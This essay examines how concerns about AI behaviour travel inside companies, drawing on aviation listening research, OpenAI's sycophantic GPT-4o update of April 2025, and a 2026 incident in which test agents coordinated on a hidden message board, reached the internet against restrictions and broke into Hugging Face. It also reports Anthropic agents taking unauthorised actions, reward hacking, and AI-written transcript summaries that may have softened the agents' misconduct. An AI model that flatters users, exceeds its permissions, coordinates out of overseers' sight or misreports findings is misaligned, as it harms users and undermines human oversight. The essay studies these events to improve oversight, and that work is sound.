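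A crew can engage with a concern and still reach the wrong answer. Before Air New Zealand 901 hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the first officer asked where the mountain was. A guide on the flight deck replied that it was to the left, 20 or 25 miles away, and the flight engineer discussed the high ground with him. Everyone took part, but the position they agreed on was wrong. Pandolfo and colleagues therefore argue that listening prevents harm only when it gives the crew a shared and accurate picture of the situation.

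Their sample includes warnings that worked, which the 172 transcripts mostly lack. But the near misses come from radio recordings and the crashes mostly from cockpit recorders, so the successful warnings are largely exchanges with controllers, who can order a crew to stop or turn. These exchanges reveal little about how a first officer persuades a captain. The researchers also identified dismissing and token listening partly from what happened next, using the accident reports, so some of the link between poor listening and bad outcomes comes from how they defined poor listening.

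Pandolfo extended the analysis to 412 incidents in her doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025). She found that good listening helped crews regain their grasp of the situation, and that incidents were less severe when they did. This is the best statistical support so far for training the listener as well as the speaker. The finding is still a correlation, and crews in less serious trouble may find it easier both to listen and to survive.

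The coding scheme behind the thesis could also improve how CRM is evaluated. According to LSE's *Listening that saves lives* (2025), researchers can use it to measure how people respond to concerns before and after a course. Simulator sessions would be the easiest place to start. Comparing trained and untrained crews on ordinary flights would be more informative, but airlines guard the recordings of those flights for commercial and legal reasons.

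## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts before a release

OpenAI reports that some of the expert testers who tried an update to its chatbot ChatGPT in April 2025 thought before the release that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later. The public has no record of what the testers said, whereas investigators of an air crash can usually play back the crew's words.

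The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

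Some of ChatGPT's responses were silly, and others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

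### How training came to favour agreement

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and each answer gets scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and how likely it is to please users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on which signals the developers include and how much weight they give each one.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

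Two changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 4 and 9. Each change moves 15 per cent of the total weight from the primary signal to users' ratings. After one change the frank answer still scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.45, but after both the flattering answer leads by 6.9 to 6.8.

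| Answer | Primary signal only | After one change (85:15) | After both changes (70:30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6.0 | 6.45 | 6.9 |

Training still favours the frank answer after either change alone, but starts to favour the flattering one after both. A developer who tested the changes separately would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

OpenAI was less sure about the effect of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that staff found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also blamed the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Both the weighting and the system message could have contributed.

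### What the checks could detect

OpenAI described four kinds of checks on a new model. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others keep the old one, so the company can compare how the two groups respond.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using prepared test sets | Generally good |
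| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Some thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Only the safety evaluations were set up to block a launch, and they mainly tested whether people could misuse the model, not whether it would praise a well-meaning user's bad idea. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy.

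The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were also more likely to come back daily, but flattery could explain that too. OpenAI therefore could not tell from these figures whether the model had become more useful or just more agreeable.

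A public test for sycophancy had existed for 18 months. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) introduced SycophancyEval and tried it on five AI assistants, including two of OpenAI's. In one part, the researchers asked the assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematics, first without any stated preference from the user and then with one. They counted how often the second comments were more positive.

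That measure might have missed the April problem. A model that praised every poem would already do so in its neutral comments, so learning that the user liked the poem might change little. OpenAI would also have needed to compare the new model's neutral comments with the previous version's. Still, the researchers had published their code and data, so OpenAI could have adapted them.

### What the testers said

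OpenAI puts quotation marks around "felt" but not around "slightly off", so "slightly" may be the company's own word, added when it summarised the testers' remarks a week after the launch. A reader who attributes the whole phrase to the testers could wrongly blame them for softening the warning.

A second first-hand source is an anonymous member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. This person told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the new version, known internally as HH, felt off. The reporters write that HH was too prone to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees also told them that the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

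This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel may have been part of that discussion, without anyone formally calling HH sycophantic. Or the team may have warned about sycophancy in terms that never reached the people writing OpenAI's account. The testers' notes might show which happened, but OpenAI has not published them.

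Later retellings made the warning firmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, from February 2026, reports that an internal team warned about the planned update's sycophancy and that management overrode the team because engagement came first. That may be true, but the article draws on the New York Times investigation and adds no new testimony about what the testers said.

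Neither first-hand account shows that deference made the testers vague. Their job was to judge how the model felt to use, and OpenAI asked them to do so informally. Some employees spoke to the New York Times anonymously because they feared losing their jobs for talking to reporters, but this does not show that they were afraid to criticise a model to their managers.

Real doubt explains the testers' wording at least as well as softening does. A tester who has noticed that the model praises too much, but has no figure for how much is normal, can honestly say only that it feels off. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the testers may have had no way to connect that term with what they were noticing, and they had no deployment test to measure it.

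### The decision to launch

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between the good test results and the "subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". In a blog post named after OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated tests and A/B results than to the testers' vibe checks.

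By this account, the testers' warning reached someone who weighed it and decided against it. In the terms Pandolfo and colleagues use for aircrews, this is closer to declining a concern than to ignoring one. The account gives no sign that anyone questioned the testers further. A manager could have asked for the five conversations that bothered them most, or had them compare old and new answers without knowing which was which. Either would have taken days at most, and the company was not under the time pressure of an aircrew running low on fuel.

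OpenAI does not disclose how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they objected to most changes in tone, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence against launching it. Georgetown Law's list of open questions in July 2025 included who had authorised the release and what internal reports existed.

Another sign of trouble had come in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of odd emails. The senders described incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The senders were describing a wonderful experience, so readers had to infer that it might be a hazard. The emails also predated HH, which suggests that the problem did not begin with it.

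OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained over the weekend, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of those was the March version, which OpenAI had just brought back. They report that the company did not want to go back further and lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

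### What became of the promises

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to consider stopping a launch over behaviour problems. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI did not specify in the account how many testers would have to object, or who would decide.

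The sycophancy test appeared within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the next main model, lists scores on which lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it, and 0.040 for a version that reasons before answering. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

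These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. A model trained this way may learn what the grader rewards, and a similar test would then overstate the progress. The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o rather than with HH, so it cannot show whether the test would have caught the April update. The section on sycophancy gives no score at which OpenAI would refuse to launch.

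Outside research makes the improvement more credible. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions two studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

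OpenAI also developed tests for related problems. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. By November, OpenAI's standard checks before a release covered emotional reliance and mental health, including signs of delusion or mania, according to its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*. Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what such tests contained.

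A bad score on the new tests did not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 although it reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on both mental health and emotional reliance, as *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* notes. GPT-5.1 still did much better than the model from August.

A release in August 2026 is a closer test of the promise. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, disclosed a statistically significant decline in policy compliance in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of compliant replies fell from 96.7 per cent for the June model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI released the model, saying that online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

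As in April 2025, reassuring evidence from live use outweighed a worrying result before release. But this time the online experiments measured harmful replies rather than what users enjoyed, which makes them much better evidence. The offline conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. The decision to launch may have been reasonable, but it shows that OpenAI did not take its promise to mean that any bad proxy measurement would stop a launch. The report's table of contents includes emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test without publishing the score there.

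Another new method might catch problems that no existing test covers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. Staff can then look for unwanted behaviour in ordinary exchanges before any user sees it. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the results have informed decisions about deployment, though the announcement does not mention sycophancy.

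With this method, a tester who thought a model felt off could ask for a few thousand old and new replies to compare. The method would work better for common faults, such as excessive praise, than for rare ones, because it cannot reliably measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one reply at a time, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

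By September 2026, OpenAI had allowed some behaviour tests to block a model at an earlier stage. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, could block the model even from use inside the company. This was part of OpenAI's protection against harmful cyber actions rather than flattery. It also relied on a formal evaluation, whereas the promise of May 2025 extended to testers' impressions. Outsiders cannot easily check that part of the promise, because OpenAI might never disclose that it had delayed a launch over a tester's unease.

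## What happens to staff concerns about AI behaviour inside companies

In April 2025, the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off at least got their doubts to the people deciding on its release. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw AI agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet against the company's restrictions. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders handling a security incident caused by such agents did not know the agents had a way to communicate. OpenAI's account describes what the team saw but not how they reported it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team understated it.

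### Why employees keep bad news to themselves

One small study suggests that most employees have at some point kept a concern from their boss. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, recruited through part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to tell their superiors about something they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

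Some interviewees had kept quiet about pay or an idle colleague, but 35 per cent of all interviewees had kept quiet about problems with how their organisation worked. A man at a non-profit organisation said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process. He was probably the quoted interviewee whose position was most like that of a tester at an AI company.

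Most people gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a promotion | 22.5% |
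| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

These figures are rough. Each interviewee counts for 2.5 percentage points, so only three people separate fear of a label from fear of punishment.

The study also provides little evidence about doubt. The interviewers asked about issues that already concerned people, so anyone who had only wondered whether something was wrong had less reason to mention it. The first answer in the table comes closest to describing doubt, since a new employee may keep quiet either because she has no standing or because she isn't sure she understood what she saw.

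Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also reluctant to raise it, so a manager who hears nothing may be the only person on the team who doesn't know about the problem.

Staff may also soften a concern rather than stay silent about it. Milliken and colleagues cite studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down the negative parts of what they told their superiors. They seemed to do this most when they wanted promotion and distrusted their boss, though the findings on this are inconsistent.

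Employees can also hold back without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs, which helped to explain silence beyond what other factors could:

- the boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally;
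- you need solid data or a solution before you speak;
- you should not go over your boss's head;
- you should not embarrass your boss in front of others;
- speaking up will hurt your career.

According to a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people sometimes experience their reluctance to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than fear. A reassuring manager may have little effect on an employee who thinks raising half-formed worries is bad manners.

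The belief that people need solid data before they speak up matters most for AI. An employee who has seen a model do something odd once usually has no statistics, explanation or remedy. If she waits until she has them, she is holding back because she has real doubts, but she must also believe that uncertain observations are not worth reporting. She needs to know that her manager wants to hear about the odd event before anyone can explain it.

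Rank may make a junior employee less likely to raise concerns about AI behaviour. Morrison, See and Pan studied employee silence through a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that they found a sense of powerlessness to be a key reason employees stay silent.

### Where a concern about a model can weaken

Suppose a tester writes: "One agent left a note and another one answered it. I don't think they should be able to do that, and I haven't found out how they did." Her manager puts "some unexpected communication between agents" in a weekly summary. A colleague filling in a risk form rates the issue "medium", because nothing has broken. At the release meeting, the managers look only at issues rated "high".

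Nobody in this invented example is timid or dishonest. The tester stated both her observation and her doubt, but her most worrying point, that she didn't know how the agents had done it, was lost in the first summary because summaries leave things out.

Some of these losses have happened at AI companies, while others are only inferences from research on different workplaces.

| Stage | How the concern can weaken | Evidence from AI companies |
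|---|---|---|
| First report | The employee stays silent, waits for proof or tones the matter down | Inferred. Nobody has shown that the GPT-4o testers softened their wording |
| Summary or handover | Details drop out, or the report never reaches the right team | Documented at OpenAI in 2026 as missing information, not as softened wording |
| Score or risk rating | The tests do not measure what worried the employee, or the rating hides her uncertainty | Partly documented. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. The effect of a low rating is inferred |
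| Decision | Someone understands the concern and goes ahead anyway | Documented in the GPT-4o release and in a decision about a test in June 2026 |

### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It ran them as agents, each working through a long task by itself with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

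OpenAI published a technical report about the incident on 26 August. It lists four occasions when people or monitoring tools noticed something was wrong.

| Date | Who or what noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board |
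| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then security responders | Suspicious network activity, which the responders traced to agents in the hacking test and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert, then incident responders | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI shut the service down that day, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
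| 19 July | A monitoring tool | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

If the team's sighting was on 26 May, the day agents first reached the internet this way, OpenAI took 54 days to begin stopping the hacking tests. It began stopping them 22 days after the June alert. The break-in began 46 days after 26 May and 14 days after the alert.

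The May sighting is the only one of the four that began with employees rather than an alert. OpenAI wrote that the team "observed an agent engage in message board activity". The company wrote this summary three months later, so it doesn't show what the team wrote at the time. They may have raised an alarm that a manager dismissed, mentioned it tentatively, or told nobody outside the team.

Staff may also have thought the behaviour was unimportant. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend, as a common problem in training. Staff who see agents cheat every week could easily assume a new trick was another routine case, and then they would have had no strong warning to soften.

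Deference does not easily explain what happened on 27 June. The first alert came from software, and the responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board and moving around the network. The on-call staff then judged that the test could continue, so they seem to have heard the warning and decided not to act on it. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but responders may find signs of hacking less alarming when they come from a hacking test.

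On 5 July, OpenAI staff quickly took the damaged service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and they told the outside developer about the flaw the next day. But the leaders in charge did not know that the message board existed, although responders to the earlier incident had correctly identified it eight days before.

Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. Agents set up a new one on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. A leader who knew about the earlier board would have had reason to ask, before restarting, whether the agents would look for another way to communicate. Without that knowledge, a leader could reasonably treat the incident as a security flaw that the team had fixed.

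OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the May sighting but omits the 27 June alert from its timeline. The technical report shows that on-call staff had much of the relevant information and decided to carry on, but a reader of the timeline alone could conclude that OpenAI's main problem was passing news between teams.

Press accounts differ over how much OpenAI knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. One team had seen agents online without permission, but that does not mean the whole company knew or that anyone with authority understood the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on"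 several signs, because OpenAI did both on different dates.

OpenAI itself concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had reasons unrelated to rank for phrasing this carefully. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it about the incident that same week, and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

### What outside investigators could check

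OpenAI also invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The agreed questions were about the agents, not the staff. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

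Their report therefore can't confirm or correct OpenAI's account of who noticed what. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but the public has only a few sentences of paraphrase about the staff who noticed the problem.

The work of Wijk and colleagues also showed a newer way that concerns can be weakened, through summaries written by AI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them and pick out excerpts. They found that the summaries were often written from the viewpoint of the agent under review and failed to highlight the most important findings. They worried that this had made the reviewed agents' conduct look better than it was.

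In this documented case, AI summaries may have toned down bad news about AI behaviour. This can happen even when no one is being polite to a superior. A manager who relies on such summaries could receive a mild account of something that would have alarmed any employee who read the original. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken a small part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific case of this.

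### Anthropic's audit gave no warning

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Staff may not have noticed the incidents when they happened, so the delay does not prove that anyone ignored a warning.

In a later assessment, Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. Such audits turn concerns into tests, and a model can pass them all if none covers the situation in which it behaves badly. Anthropic has since added tests that directly target this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

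Once Anthropic knew about the incidents, it described them fairly directly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as blaming "a failure of operational security", along with two faults in the models' behaviour. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff could review them manually.

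### When internal doubts did stop work

OpenAI also halted work in August 2026, this time on a tentative judgement. It said that its upcoming Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability" and therefore required its strictest security for work involving them. A significant number of training runs and tests remained paused until they met that standard.

"May" expresses the same kind of doubt as a first officer's "I think we may be low". It had an effect because the company had set a consequence for even possible critical capability, so nobody had to prove the danger first. The Hugging Face incident had also made the company's leaders more receptive, so the same word might have had less effect in June.

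The clearest contrary case came in September. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The unease of GPT-4o testers 17 months earlier had not stopped a launch.

The two decisions are not a fair test of whether OpenAI now listens better to employees. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from formal tests of the fault that had led to the Hugging Face attack, whereas the evidence against GPT-4o was an impression that the tests contradicted. Stopping a launch over a tester's hunch, despite good scores on everything else, would be much stronger evidence of a change.

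Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the temporary pauses but objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His point also applies to warnings, because employees who cannot predict what managers will do with a concern have less reason to raise it.

Some employees have raised their concerns together and in public. In 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August post that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter on the subject. These employees were not too deferential to speak, and some of their bosses agreed with them.

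A mass letter reduces several of the risks in Milliken's table. Colleagues can hardly label someone a troublemaker for joining 1,100 others, and each signatory learns that the others share the worry. But people could sign because of a general opinion about the speed of AI development. A manager would not learn from the letter that a particular agent had done something odd, and an employee who had seen this could sign without reporting it.

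### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In the best-known dispute about speech at an AI company, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company then released most former employees from the agreement not to criticise it.

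Ending the agreements mainly helped people who were ready to criticise OpenAI in public. The agreements did not forbid a tester from telling her manager that a model worried her, though they could have affected her indirectly if she saw resigning as her last resort and knew what it might cost. Ending them would not help an employee who is unsure whether she has seen a problem.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests that they thought their names would cost them something. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

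- not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate for such criticism;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first and last commitments are for employees willing to take their concerns outside the company. The second could help someone who is fairly sure of a danger but afraid of her boss. Only the third is likely to help a hesitant employee, and it is the hardest to enforce, because a company can announce an open culture without its managers becoming any easier to talk to.

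The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an employee may notice that a model flatters people, which can be harmful without being illegal.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger, whether to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports.

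Because the law covers reports to a superior, it is useful to employees who don't want to take a concern outside the company. But its conditions exclude many early concerns. It applies to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher probably qualifies, while a designer who judges a chatbot's tone may not. Unless the company has broken the law's own rules, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

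The team at OpenAI in May 2026 would have struggled to meet that standard. They had seen agents leave messages and reach the internet, and few people would conclude from this alone that 50 lives were at risk. The GPT-4o testers would have had an even weaker case. The law therefore best protects employees who have already resolved most of their doubt.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that her information indicates such a danger or a breach of the law. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action taken, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

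Requiring updates is a modest rule about listening, and it addresses the belief that speaking up is futile, which a quarter of Milliken's interviewees gave as a reason for silence. Anonymity may help protect staff from being labelled or damaging their relationships, although in a team of five the manager might easily guess who wrote the report.

The schedule is slow for an AI test. If the May team had used the channel on 26 May, OpenAI would have had to give them one update before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A channel like this suits a persistent problem better than a problem that agents can make much worse in a weekend.

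### Making doubt a reason to stop

The rules OpenAI announced after the incident may help a hesitant employee more than a right to report concerns outside the company. Automated monitors now scan agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts trigger calls to staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

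On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule they would need a reason to continue, so "we can't tell" would be enough to pause. Like a standard callout in a cockpit, the rule sets out in advance what staff must do.

OpenAI is also drawing up severity levels that will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and plans to clarify who may stop a test. An employee who saw agents coordinating on a message board could then report that this met a written condition, without having to know how the board worked or persuade anyone that it was dangerous.

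Much depends on how OpenAI handles problems that staff notice, rather than those its monitors flag. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The team that saw agents using a message board in May did so about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's plan covers "employee detection of misaligned behavior", which the company promises to escalate "appropriately", but the 30-minute rule applies only to staff whom the monitoring system has paged.
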